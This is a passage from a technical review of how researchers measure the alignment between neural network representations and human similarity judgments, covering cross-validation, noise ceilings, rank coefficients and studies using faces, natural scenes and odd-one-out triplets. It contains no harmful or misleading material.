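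An estimate from four people is rough, and this one is below the means of both layer 5 and layer 9. Over many experiments such errors cancel out, because the layer used to predict a participant's judgments is never chosen using those judgments. However, the method slightly underestimates the best layer's score, because the layer chosen from the other participants' judgments is sometimes not the best.

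### The images are still the same

The left-out participant judged the same images as everyone else. A layer can suit a particular set of faces by chance, for instance because several pairs differ mainly in a feature the layer is sensitive to. All participants' judgments will then favour that layer, including those of the left-out participant.

In the example with 16 layers, suppose that the true correlation across all faces of the same kind is 0.40, and that half of the error variance comes from the participants and half from the selection of images. Leave-one-participant-out selection then gives an expected score of about 0.44, which is better than 0.49 but still too high. Guo and colleagues average over twelve sets of faces in each condition, but this doesn't remove the bias because they choose the layer separately within each set. The bias matters less for comparing their six networks,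 which all have 16 layers, than for judging how far the networks are from the noise ceiling.

Other recent studies choose the layer on one set of stimuli and score it on another. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) splits each dataset in two this way. For human similarity judgments, the two parts contain different concepts, so the same kind of object can't appear in both. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) picks the layer on training images and scores it on test images. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025), which compares audio networks with brain scans, rotates which sounds are held out so that all of them contribute to the final score.

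These procedures have the opposite weakness, because the same participants provide the data for choosing the layer and for scoring it. A layer can therefore score highest because it fits the judgments of those particular people.

### Holding out people and images together

Schütt and colleagues address both problems with two-factor cross-validation. A network whose best layer is unknown fits their definition of a "selection model", which states only that one of a given set of RDMs is correct. The researcher divides the participants and the images into groups. In each round, the researcher sets aside one group of each, picks the layer that best predicts the remaining participants' judgments of the remaining images, and scores it on the set-aside participants' judgments of the set-aside images.

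This discards a lot of data, because a dissimilarity counts towards the score only if both of its images are in the same test group. With 60 images in five groups of 12, each group contains 66 pairs, so only 330 of the 1,770 pairs count. The score then depends noticeably on how the images are grouped, so Schütt and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random groupings. They use two groups for the smallest image sets and five for sets of 40 or more, and say they chose these numbers ad hoc.

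In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, each face appears in only one pair, so a researcher could choose the layer on some trials and score it on the others without discarding any pairs.

### How much would the score change in a new experiment?

Cross-validation removes the bias from a score but doesn't show how precise the score is. Researchers often compare two networks by testing the difference between their scores across participants. This test shows whether the difference would hold for new people who see the same images, but researchers usually want conclusions that extend beyond those images.

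Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good on a pool of 1,000 stimuli, and gave each simulated experiment a random sample from it. A valid test would find a significant difference in 5% of experiments. Tests that allowed only for variation between participants found one in up to 60% of experiments, and the error rate grew with the number of participants. In any one sample of stimuli, one model is slightly better by chance, and data from a large group of participants give a very precise estimate of that chance advantage.

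Their solution is a two-factor bootstrap. A bootstrap simulates new experiments by drawing from the existing data with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The two-factor version redraws both participants and images, then recalculates the scores to measure how much they vary. It leaves out dissimilarities between two copies of the same image, because these are zero in every RDM and including them would raise all the scores.

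The simple version of this method overstates the uncertainty. The true variance of a score is the sum of three parts, due to the sampling of people (P), the sampling of images (I) and measurement noise (N). Redrawing only people gives P + N, because the noise varies along with the people. Redrawing only images gives I + N. Redrawing both gives P + I + 3N, which counts the noise three times. The corrected estimate combines the three results:

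2 × [(P + N) + (I + N)] − (P + I + 3N) = P + I + N

If P is 1, I is 4 and N is 2, the three bootstraps give 3, 6 and 11, and the corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, the true total. In simulations, the correction was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 images. When they also need to choose a layer, Schütt and colleagues run the whole cross-validation inside each bootstrap sample.

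Guo and colleagues instead use a regression that gives each participant and each trial its own baseline. The baselines account for trials that are hard for every network, but not for trials that favour one network over another, an effect shared by all twelve people who judged the trial. The researchers tried more complex versions, including some that let the differences between networks vary, but these didn't give stable estimates. Small differences between networks may therefore look more certain than they are.

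### Ties, distances and averages

If a model predicts ties, the choice of rank coefficient can determine which model scores higher. For example, a person might rank six face pairs from 1 to 6. A category model predicts only that the first three pairs are similar and the last three are different. A more detailed model ranks the pairs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5.

| Model | Spearman's ρ | ρₐ | Kendall's τ_A |
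|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.878 | 0.771 | 0.600 |
| Detailed | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.600 |

The category model wins on Spearman's ρ, loses on ρₐ and draws on τ_A. Spearman's ρ gives tied pairs their average rank (2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5) and then rescales the list to the same spread as a full ranking, which rewards the category model for leaving the order within each group open. The ρₐ coefficient is the average score that the model would get if its ties were broken at random. Schütt and colleagues give a formula that makes actual random draws unnecessary:

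ρₐ = 12·Σx̄ₖȳₖ / (m³ − m) − 3(m + 1) / (m − 1)

Here x̄ₖ and ȳₖ are the ranks of pair k in the two lists, with average ranks for ties, and m is the number of pairs. For the category model the sum is 87, which gives 0.771. If no model predicts ties, Nili and colleagues consider Spearman's ρ a good alternative to τ_A, which is slower to compute.

People's similarity judgments can contain ties, which are rare among distances in a network layer. In the task by Guo and colleagues, participants could place face pairs side by side at the same height, and the researchers handled these ties with the random-order formula. Such ties limit every model's score and lower the noise ceiling. For example, if a participant sorts six pairs into two groups of three, no ranking can score above 0.771.

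Distance measures can order the pairs differently, so trying several and keeping the best adds to the selection bias. Three measures for each of 16 layers make 48 candidates. If their errors were independent, the expected maximum in the earlier example would rise from 0.49 to 0.51. Researchers can avoid this added bias by fixing the measure in advance or by choosing it together with the layer within the cross-validation.

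A model's raw score can be much lower against individuals than against the group average, as the brain recordings from Berlin showed. Leave-one-participant-out selection requires comparing the model with individuals, because it computes a separate score for each participant.

### Training the same network again

Training the same network twice from different random weights produces somewhat different RDMs. Researchers still tend to treat a network's RDM as exact, because a trained network normally produces the same activations whenever it processes the same image. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, changed only the initial weights and found that RDMs differed between runs, with larger differences in deeper layers. This was true for several architectures and distance measures. The effect is small in early layers. *Diverse task-driven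 modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* cites their result for the third layer of AlexNet, where consistency between runs was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, argue that this variation is a neglected source of noise. Ordinary noise ceilings allow only for noise in the human data. Chen and Bonner propose a limit called integrated reliability, √(r_model × r_data), where r_model is the agreement between training runs and r_data is the reliability of the data. The same geometric mean appears in the correction for attenuation. If average judgments have a reliability of 0.75 and a layer's RDMs correlate at 0.80 between runs, the limit is √0.60 = 0.77 instead of √0.75 = 0.87. A network that scores 0.60 then reaches 77% of the limit instead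 of 69%.

Chen and Bonner tested the measure on simulated models and brains whose true similarity they knew. A score well below integrated reliability meant that the two representations really differed. When a score reached that limit, the model might already be right, or it might have faults that only more reliable models and data could reveal. In real image networks and brain scans, the dimensions that carried most of the variation were both reliable and similar across the two. Similarity fell quickly in dimensions with less variation, even though many of these were still reliable in both, so noise can't explain the whole mismatch. Their conference abstract from the same year, *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, extends the approach to a single ceiling that covers variation across trials, participants and training runs.

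The lower limit is appropriate for a claim about a training objective, such as whether learning to identify faces leads to humanlike representations, because differences between training runs are then noise. The ordinary ceiling is appropriate if the claim is about one particular trained network, since that network's RDM is fixed, including its peculiarities. Researchers can reduce the noise between runs by training several networks and averaging their RDMs. By the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula, if the RDMs from three runs correlate with one another at 0.80, their average has a reliability of 0.92.

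Guo and colleagues trained each of their six networks three times from different random starting weights. They used the extra copies to design and check the sets of faces, and compared only one copy of each network with the human judgments. Their statistical tests account for chance variation between participants and trials, but not between training runs. Some of the differences between training objectives could therefore be due to the starting weights, especially where a late layer was the best predictor.

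## Studies with ratings and arrangements of sampled images

In most comparisons of networks with people, researchers choose images that cover some domain, such as objects, faces or natural scenes, without checking whether the candidate models disagree about them. Participants rate or arrange the images, and the researchers rank the models by how well they match the judgments. Researchers have consistently found that deep networks predict a good part of perceived similarity, but they have had less success in showing which network models it best.

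### Objects, categories and better classifiers

An early study, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017), used 92 photographs of people, animals, natural objects and artefacts, cut out and placed on a grey background. Sixteen participants each spent an hour arranging them by similarity. The researchers used Kendall's τ_A to compare the judgments with every layer of VGG-16 and the eight-layer AlexNet.

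They also built rival models from words. Fifteen other people listed visual features of the images (such as "eye", "red" or "curved") and categories (such as "face" or "animal"), and another 14 checked which labels applied to each image. The researchers merged labels that nearly always occurred together, which left 120 features and 114 categories. In these models, the more two images' labels differ, the more dissimilar the images are. The researchers fitted weights to the labels, and to the units or filters in each network layer, and scored every model on images left out of the fitting.

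In both networks, the last layer predicted the judgments better than the other layers did. AlexNet's last layer beat every feature model, and VGG-16's beat all of them except the one that combined all the features. But all the category models, except one built only from narrow categories such as "great dane", beat every layer of both networks. No layer reached the noise ceiling. The category models came close to it, and adding a network's last layer to the full category model didn't improve its predictions.

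The image set mixed human faces, monkeys, fruit and tools, which probably encouraged participants to sort by category. The instructions didn't say which properties to use, yet 15 of the 16 participants reported sorting by category, and most of them used shape and colour only within a category. With such a set, capturing fine resemblances among tools does little to improve a network's match to the human judgments.

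VGG-16 predicted the judgments no better than AlexNet, although it made fewer errors (29.5% against 42.6%) when classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, looked for the same pattern in 26 image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. Their 480 participants judged 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs by picking the most and least similar pairs from a set, which gave 30 observations per pair. The researchers computed the cosine similarity of each pair in every convolutional and fully connected layer.

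The best layer, from GoogLeNet (2015), reached a Spearman's correlation of 0.774. Layers of VGG-M-1024 (2014) and DarkNet-19 (2017) reached 0.741 and 0.740. GoogLeNet classifies 66.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most accurate network in the study. Günther and colleagues speculate that training penalises a network equally for confusing two species of salamander and for confusing a salamander with a toaster. Networks may therefore learn to emphasise fine details, while people respond more to overall form.

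Their analysis of accuracy covers more than similarity ratings, because they ranked each network by its average standing on five tasks. Two of the tasks measured response times, and no layer correlated with those times at more than 0.23. Networks of medium accuracy tended to do best. They also chose and scored each network's best layer on the same data, but with 3,000 pairs the resulting inflation should be small. The lack of a noise ceiling is a bigger problem, because if the ceiling is only slightly above 0.774, better classifiers had little room to improve.

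All 26 networks had learned from object labels. The conference paper *Predicting human perceptual similarity and memory false alarms* (Kurilenko, Le and colleagues, 2024) added networks trained in other ways. DINOv2 learns from photographs without labels, and CLIP learns to match photographs with text. The paper also tested three older classifiers, a language model given written descriptions of the images, a comparison of raw pixels and a simple category model. One group of 45 people arranged 25 images from five categories, and another 54 people arranged 30 images of "space", so that category couldn't help. Both groups were told to judge visual similarity.

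DINOv2 scored significantly higher than every other model on both sets. On the mixed set, CLIP and the language model also beat the category model, the reverse of the 2017 result. However, the newer category model recorded only whether two images belonged to the same category, out of five, while the older one combined 114 categories at several levels.

DINOv2 was also the only model that didn't score significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling. This was clear for the space images (p = 0.197). For the mixed set, the p-value of 0.00135 was just above the threshold of 0.00125, which Kurilenko and colleagues had corrected for multiple tests. This correction reduces false claims of a difference, but here it also made it easier for a model to count as reaching the ceiling. At the usual threshold of 0.05, DINOv2's score on the mixed set would be significantly below the lower bound.

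### Faces sampled from a graphics model

When all the images are faces, participants can't sort them into obvious categories such as animals and tools. For *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (2022), Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues generated faces with the Basel face model (BFM), a computer graphics model built from three-dimensional scans of 200 adults. The BFM describes a face with 398 numbers, half for its shape and half for its colouring and texture. Each number is the face's distance from the average face along one dimension, in standard deviations, so distances in the model reflect how much real faces vary.

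The researchers chose 232 pairs of faces to cover this space systematically, combining eight distances from the average face with eight angles between the two faces. The pairs ranged from identical faces to faces at opposite extremes, and some of the extreme faces looked slightly like caricatures.

Twenty-six participants placed the face pairs on a large touchscreen, eight pairs at a time, with more dissimilar pairs higher up. Example pairs marked the two ends of the scale. Participants also placed a line below which the two faces in a pair looked like the same person. Everyone judged all 232 pairs in two sessions. Six months later, 15 of them judged a second set with new faces but the same distances and angles.

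| Judgments compared | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Same person, first set, two sessions | 0.85 |
| Different people, first set | 0.80 |
| Different people, second set | 0.79 |
| Same person, first set against second set | 0.76 and 0.77 |

A noise ceiling combines each person's inconsistency with stable differences between people, but repeated sessions allow the two to be separated. If the figures of 0.85 and 0.80 both refer to single sessions, correction for attenuation gives a correlation of 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 between two people's stable judgments. People therefore differed slightly in how they saw these faces, but most of their disagreement came from the same inconsistency that appeared when one person repeated the task.

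The last row helps to explain the results for the models. A pair in the first set and its counterpart in the second show different faces, and share only their distances from the average face and the angle between them. Yet a person's judgments of one set predicted their judgments of the other almost as well as a repeat of the same set did. A model that roughly tracks how far apart two faces are in the BFM will therefore score well, whatever features it uses. (The gap between 0.85 and 0.77 could partly reflect the six months between sessions.)

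Jozwik and colleagues compared 16 models of very different kinds:

- distances and angles in the BFM itself;
- the active appearance model, which describes the positions of landmarks on a photograph of a face and the texture around them;
- simpler image measures, including raw pixels and GIST, a summary of the strength of edges at different orientations and scales;
- the three-dimensional surface of the face, and the positions, distances and ratios of features such as eyes and mouth;
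- six neural networks, four of them versions of VGG-16 trained on different tasks.

Performance was measured with Pearson's correlation, using each network's highest-scoring layer. In the first set, VGG-Face, a version of VGG-16 trained to identify people in photographs, scored highest, though not significantly higher than the active appearance model. Distance in the Basel Face Model (BFM) fell slightly short of the noise ceiling, and only these two models did significantly better than it. Angles in the BFM and ratios of distances between facial features predicted the judgments poorly. Training VGG-16 on faces from the BFM gave no advantage over training it on photographs, even though all the test faces came from the BFM.

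VGG-Face scored highest on the second set too, but not significantly higher than object-trained VGG-16, AlexNet, the active appearance model or GIST. This time, most of the 16 models reached the noise ceiling.

This is weak evidence for those models, because the second set had the same geometry as the first and nothing suggests that the models described human perception better. Jozwik and colleagues think the likely cause is greater measurement noise, since fewer people took part and each completed only one session. Agreement between participants hardly changed, at 0.79, so the main effect may have been less precise estimates of the ceiling and of the differences between models.

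A second reason for caution is that the models made similar predictions. The correlation between two models' predicted dissimilarities averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.99. Several models each explained a very small amount of variance in the judgments that no other model did. A weighted combination of all the models did no better than the best single one, which suggests that GIST and VGG-Face did not capture different parts of human perception.

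The images also suited the simpler models, because every face looked straight ahead under the same lighting. Turning a head or moving a lamp greatly changes the edges in a photograph without changing who the person is, so GIST would probably do worse if pose and lighting varied, while distances in the BFM would stay the same. Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed view made it harder to reject models that work directly from images, and they suggest choosing stimuli for which the models make different predictions, as Guo and colleagues later did.

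### Natural scenes, captions and individual brains

Several recent studies use the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans from eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. The scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers now commonly use the same 100 of these photographs to test similarity judgments.

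In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues had 63 new participants arrange these 100 images and, in a separate session, 100 captions describing them. Each task lasted up to 45 minutes. The average RDM for the images correlated with the average RDM for the captions at 0.781, but the mean correlation between one participant's image judgments and another's caption judgments was only 0.161.

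Both numbers come from the same data, and averaging accounts for the difference. Suppose that people agree to the same extent in both tasks, with a mean correlation of r̄ between two people, and that their noise is independent. If individuals correlate at c across tasks, the averages of n people should correlate at about

c / ( r̄ + (1 − r̄)/n )

With c = 0.161 and n = 63, this equals 0.781 when r̄ is about 0.19. Two people who arrange the same scenes therefore agree far less than two people who judge the same pairs of faces (0.80). One likely reason is that 100 images make 4,950 pairs, so each estimate is based on little evidence. Scenes can also resemble each other in many ways, which people may weight differently.

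Simkova and colleagues then compared two networks with the same architecture, training images and starting weights. One was trained to name the categories in a photograph, and the other to predict the embedding of the photograph's caption, which is the vector that a language model computes for the text. From the fourth layer onwards, the caption-trained network matched both kinds of judgment better. The researchers trained each network ten times, so a lucky set of starting weights can't explain the result. However, they reversed the usual fitting procedure by weighting the participants' RDMs to predict each network's RDM, so their scores are not comparable with those of an unfitted evaluation.

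Embeddings can also compete directly with image networks. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) analysed arrangements of the 100 images by the eight people who had been scanned. They collected six captions for each image, one written by a person and five by different AI models, and embedded each caption with five language models trained only on text. They compared these with six image networks (two architectures, each trained in three ways), including versions of CLIP and DINOv2.

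Some caption embeddings matched the judgments better than any of the image networks. The best embeddings came from long, detailed machine-written captions and language models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts. Human-written captions, which averaged only 11 words, did worse. With one of the better language models, their estimated correlation with the judgments was 0.21. The best combination of captions and language model approached the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

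The embeddings contain only the visual information stated in the captions, so their success suggests that people arrange natural scenes largely by what the scenes contain. This fits the category effect in the 2017 object study, but it doesn't show that people represent images in the form of language. The results of Simkova and colleagues also suggest that captions omit some of what people use to judge images. Their caption-trained image network matched the image judgments better than the caption embeddings it had learned to predict did, while the two did equally well on the caption judgments.

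The comparison by Bavaresco and colleagues may also favour captions, because captions had more chances to produce a high score. They tested 30 combinations of caption and language model, but only six image networks. They also selected the best layer for each participant, using the same judgments that provided the score. One of the best language models has at least 46 layers, while they measured ResNet-50, one of the two image architectures, at only six depths.

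The noise ceiling is also wide. If the eight scanned participants agree with one another about as much as the 63 in the other study (0.19), the lower bound would be 0.34 and the upper bound 0.54, and the true model would score 0.44. A model could then reach the lower bound and still score 0.10 below the true model.

In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data from the same eight people to test whether a person's own brain activity predicts that person's judgments. They compared each person's arrangement with the fMRI responses that the images evoked in 19 of that person's visual regions. They also used brain-encoding models, which take an image as input and predict one person's response at each point in the scan. Each model was trained on that person's responses to about 9,000 other images.

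| Source of the predicted similarities | Mean ρ with the person's own judgments |
|---|---|
| Measured fMRI responses | 0.146 |
| Brain-encoding model | 0.198 |
| DreamSim | 0.245 |
| DreamSim, reweighted for that person | 0.314 |
| Brain-encoding model, retrained on reweighted DreamSim | 0.377 |

The encoding model predicted the judgments better than the brain responses did, even though it was trained on those responses. Chong and colleagues suggest that this is because its predictions contain less noise than the scans. DreamSim, a network trained to match the similarity judgments of people in general, predicted the judgments better still, without any information about the individual who made them.

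Reweighting DreamSim to fit each participant's judgments of 80 images improved its predictions of that person's judgments of the other 20, for all eight participants. Some of this gain may come from adapting to the arrangement task or to this set of images. But the reweighted models also reproduced much of the pattern of similarities between participants' judgments (ρ = 0.77), so they must have captured some differences between people, which a single model for everyone can't do.

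Participants with similar brain responses didn't tend to give similar judgments. Across the 28 pairs of participants, the correlation between similarity in fMRI responses and similarity in judgments was −0.19, which was not significant. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Asking a model for a rating

Reading out a layer requires access to the network's internal activity, which companies often don't provide for their largest models. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) instead asked models to rate how related pairs of words or pictures were, from 0 to 100. The ratings form an RDM, as a person's would.

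The word test used the names of 67 objects and compared the models' ratings with those of eight people. Of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed best with the group average, and it did better with text than with pictures. Ogg and colleagues also simulated 24 participants by addressing the model with different surnames and titles. The simulated participants didn't reproduce the variation among real people, and the models agreed only moderately with any one person. For pictures, the human data came from a model of people's choices in odd-one-out triplets rather than from ratings, so a mismatch could partly reflect the difference between tasks.

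*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity ratings from some models with embedding distances from others, using 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. Four families of vision-language models, which accept both images and text, rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP networks and ordinary image classifiers, the researchers computed distances between embeddings.

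When similarities were averaged over all pairs of rocks from the same two categories, the ratings from vision-language models agreed best with people's ratings, followed by CLIP and then the classifiers. Every model agreed only modestly with people on individual pairs. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so even the true model of people's judgments would have scored poorly on them.

When researchers compare images using a layer's activations, the network processes each image separately and the researchers choose a formula for comparing the two vectors. A vision-language model asked for a similarity rating receives both images together and can compare them directly. Its rating also depends on the instructions and on anything it learned from text about how people judge similarity. These ratings need not follow the mathematical rules of distance. For example, they could change with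 the order of the two items, and Ogg and colleagues had their models rate each pair in both orders.

The researcher must choose a prompt instead of a layer. With the first prompt, GPT-4o used the low end of the scale more than people did, so Sanders and colleagues wrote a second prompt that encouraged ratings in the middle. This changed the distribution of the ratings, but ratings from the two prompts still correlated at 0.923. Whole-number ratings also produce many ties, which the researchers reduced for GPT-4o by averaging its 20 most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities.

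Sanders and colleagues suggest that vision-language models did better because they compare the images with each other instead of encoding each one separately. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the models that gave ratings were different networks from those whose internal representations they measured. A direct test would compare a model's ratings with the distances between its own internal representations of the images. Until then, good ratings show that a model can predict human judgments, but not that any of its layers arranges images as people do.

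A model's similarity ratings can predict how people categorize images better than human similarity ratings do. Sanders and colleagues turned each set of ratings into an eight-dimensional map of the rocks, and used the maps to predict how people would sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. The best map from GPT-4o's ratings explained 89.5% of the variance in people's answers, and the map from human ratings explained 83.5%. When the researchers added five more dimensions rated by people to each map, the difference almost disappeared (92.8% against 92.1%). GPT-4o had rated every pair, while the human ratings were sparse and noisy, so collecting more human ratings might have removed GPT-4o's advantage.

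### Why unlike models score alike

Studies with sampled images measure models' overall agreement with human judgments, which is enough to reject poor models. They have shown that ratios of facial distances predict perceived similarity badly, and that the last layers of object classifiers match judgments of objects better than the first layers do. They are much less useful for distinguishing between models that all do fairly well.

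The reason is that sampled images usually differ in a few large ways that every competent model captures. These were the main categories in the object study and the overall distance between faces in the face study. Correlations depend heavily on such large differences. Suppose that 24 pairs of images fall into four levels of dissimilarity, with six pairs in each. If two models agree on the levels but rank the pairs within each level in opposite orders, their Spearman correlation is still 0.88, higher than the average of 0.81 among the 16 face models.

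If people's true ranking matches the first model's, the first model scores 1 and the second 0.88 in data without noise. When agreement between individuals is 0.19, as estimated for the natural scenes, noise multiplies both scores by √0.19, lowering them to 0.44 and 0.38. The difference shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.05, even though the second model gets the order of every pair within a level wrong.

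More generally, if r is the correlation between two models' predictions and k is the correlation between the judgments and the difference of the two standardised predictions, the gap between the models' scores is

k · √( 2(1 − r) )

If k is 0.2, the gap is 0.03 when the models correlate at 0.99, 0.12 when they correlate at 0.81, and 0.28 when they are uncorrelated. Testing more people makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't make the gap larger. Researchers can widen it by choosing images for which the models' predictions correlate less.

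## Studies with forced choices among images

Most studies that use ratings or arrangements include no more than a few hundred images, because each new image has to be compared with all the others. Forced choices suit much larger sets, since thousands of people can each answer a few quick questions online. The most common format is the odd-one-out triplet.

### From similarities to predicted choices

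To predict a person's choice from a network, researchers compute the similarity of each of the three pairs of images in a triplet, usually with cosine similarity. The image outside the most similar pair is the predicted odd one out. The network's accuracy is the percentage of triplets for which this prediction matches the person's choice. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 33.3%.

This rule ignores how close the decision was. A softmax function keeps that information by turning the three similarities into a probability for each choice. For images a, b and c,

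P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / ( exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T) )

Here S_bc is the similarity of b and c, and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar pair. Take a knife, a table and a candelabra, which Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, give as an example of an ambiguous triplet. Suppose a network's similarities are 0.7 for the table and candelabra, 0.5 for the knife and table, and 0.3 for the knife and candelabra. The probabilities of each object being the odd one out are then:

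| Temperature | Knife | Candelabra | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The knife is the predicted choice at every temperature, so T has no effect on accuracy. T matters when researchers use the probabilities. For example, in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tuned T so that networks simulated answers as variable as people's, to test whether the usual analysis identifies the right model.

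The formula also assumes that a third image can't change how similar two images are to each other, though it can form a more similar pair with one of them. Tversky's objection that similarity depends on context applies here as much as it does to ratings.

### The ceiling for accuracy

Suppose that 60% of people pick the knife, 30% the candelabra and 10% the table. A model does best by always predicting the knife, which is right for 60% of people. Two people picked at random agree less often, with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, because either of them may pick the candelabra or the table. A model can therefore predict a person's choice better than another person's choice does and still be well below the ceiling.

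The ceiling for a set of triplets is the average of the largest choice probability in each triplet. Agreement between two people cannot exceed it, because the sum of the squared probabilities is at most the largest probability. The gap between the two figures depends on the triplets. If people are unanimous on half of the triplets and choose at random on the other half, the ceiling is 67% and two people also agree 67% of the time. If people instead split 67%, 17% and 17% on every triplet, the ceiling is the same but two people agree only 50% of the time.

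Percentages of the ceiling look better for accuracy than they do for correlations, because guessing doesn't score zero. With a ceiling of 67%, a network that guesses already reaches half of it. A fairer measure is how far the network gets from chance to the ceiling:

(accuracy − 1/3) / (ceiling − 1/3)

### The THINGS triplets

The main collection of odd-one-out choices uses photographs from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects that people can easily name, such as animals, foods and tools. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues collected the first 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers for *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (2020). Hebart, Contier and colleagues expanded the collection to 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 people for *THINGS-data* (2023).

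Each object appears in a single photograph. Workers answered 20 triplets at a time for ten cents, and typically took just under three seconds per triplet. The researchers told them to focus on the object but did not say what should make an object the odd one out. The researchers discarded about 15% of the choices because the workers had answered too fast or too repetitively, or had given several different ages.

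Even this collection covers only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each pair of objects appears in about eight of the collected triplets. Usually only one person judged each triplet, so the researchers had to show some triplets to many people to estimate the noise ceiling. In 2020 they collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated the highest achievable accuracy at 67.2%. Hebart, Contier and colleagues give 68.9% for the original set of repeated triplets, and 68.7% and 67.7% for two new sets, each with an uncertainty of about one percentage point.

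They calculated these figures by averaging the share of people who made the most common choice. As they point out, this slightly overestimates the ceiling, because chance inflates the share of the most common choice in a sample. Avitan and Golan avoided this bias with data from 30 people who had all judged the same 1,000 triplets. They predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other 29 and were right 67.8% of the time. This estimate can be slightly too low, because the majority in a small group sometimes differs from the majority in the population. The two methods correspond to the upper and lower bounds on the ceiling for correlations, and here both give about 68%.

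This figure measures how often the majority's choice predicts an individual's choice. Researchers sometimes describe it as the rate at which two people agree, but that rate is probably lower.

People are much more consistent with themselves than with each other. When the same person saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, the two answers matched 86.3% of the time. Hebart, Contier and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on consistency because some people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between 86% and the 68% agreement between people suggests that many disagreements are stable differences in what people consider important. For example, one person may always group a candelabra with a table as furnishings, while another always groups it with a knife as metal. In the study of computer-generated faces, by contrast, most disagreement came from people's own inconsistency.

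Researchers have also fitted models directly to the choices, without any image network. Each object gets a position along a few dozen dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "colourful", and the positions are adjusted until they predict the choices. The version with 66 dimensions correctly predicts 64.1% of choices on new triplets. An earlier version with 49 dimensions, fitted to less than a third as many choices, scored 64.6%, so more data is unlikely to close the remaining gap of about four points to the noise ceiling. The gap may exist because these models also treat similarities as fixed. They are a useful reference for image networks, but can't make predictions about objects that weren't in the data.

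### Which networks predict the choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the original 1.46 million choices to ask which properties of a network make it agree with people. They tested ready-trained networks of many kinds:

- classifiers trained on ImageNet, or on a larger version of it with about 21,000 categories;
- self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels;
- three classifiers trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs meant to produce more humanlike networks;
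- ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on JFT-3B, a private Google collection;
- CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, which learned to match images with text.

The main test used one of each network's last layers, because earlier layers did worse, and did not fit the representations to the human judgments. For ImageNet classifiers, the researchers reported the better of the last two layers. With so many triplets, choosing between two layers can hardly have inflated the scores.

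A network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs was almost unrelated to its accuracy on the triplets (r = 0.099). To check whether the triplet format was responsible, the researchers built another set from the category labels of CIFAR-100, a different image collection. Better classifiers did much better on those triplets, so the weak relationship comes from the human choices and not from the format.

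Networks trained for different purposes differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared groups in which only one thing varied. Triplet accuracy changed substantially when they trained the same architecture (ResNet-50) with different objectives. It stayed about the same across architectures trained with the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. The number of parameters did not matter either among ImageNet networks with up to about 300 million parameters.

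Among self-supervised networks, those trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect rotations did worst. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 did better than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, although they did worse on ImageNet. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn by bringing together the representations of two altered copies of one photograph and pushing apart those of different photographs. The other three don't explicitly push different photographs apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that doing so improves the match with people. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because there are only five methods and they also differ in other ways.

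The evidence about training data is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Networks trained on image–text pairs or on JFT-3B generally predicted the choices better than ImageNet networks, but not consistently in the unfitted evaluation. For vehicles, the image–text networks were among the worst. Their advantage became clear only after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network to the human choices. These networks were trained on more images, more varied images and different labels, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection designed to be more humanlike, matched people less well than ImageNet networks with the same architecture.

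The same broad pattern appeared when people arranged photographs, in one set of 118 and another of 144, with 20 people arranging each set. Training objective and data affected how closely the networks matched people's judgments, while architecture and size had little effect. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to triplets.

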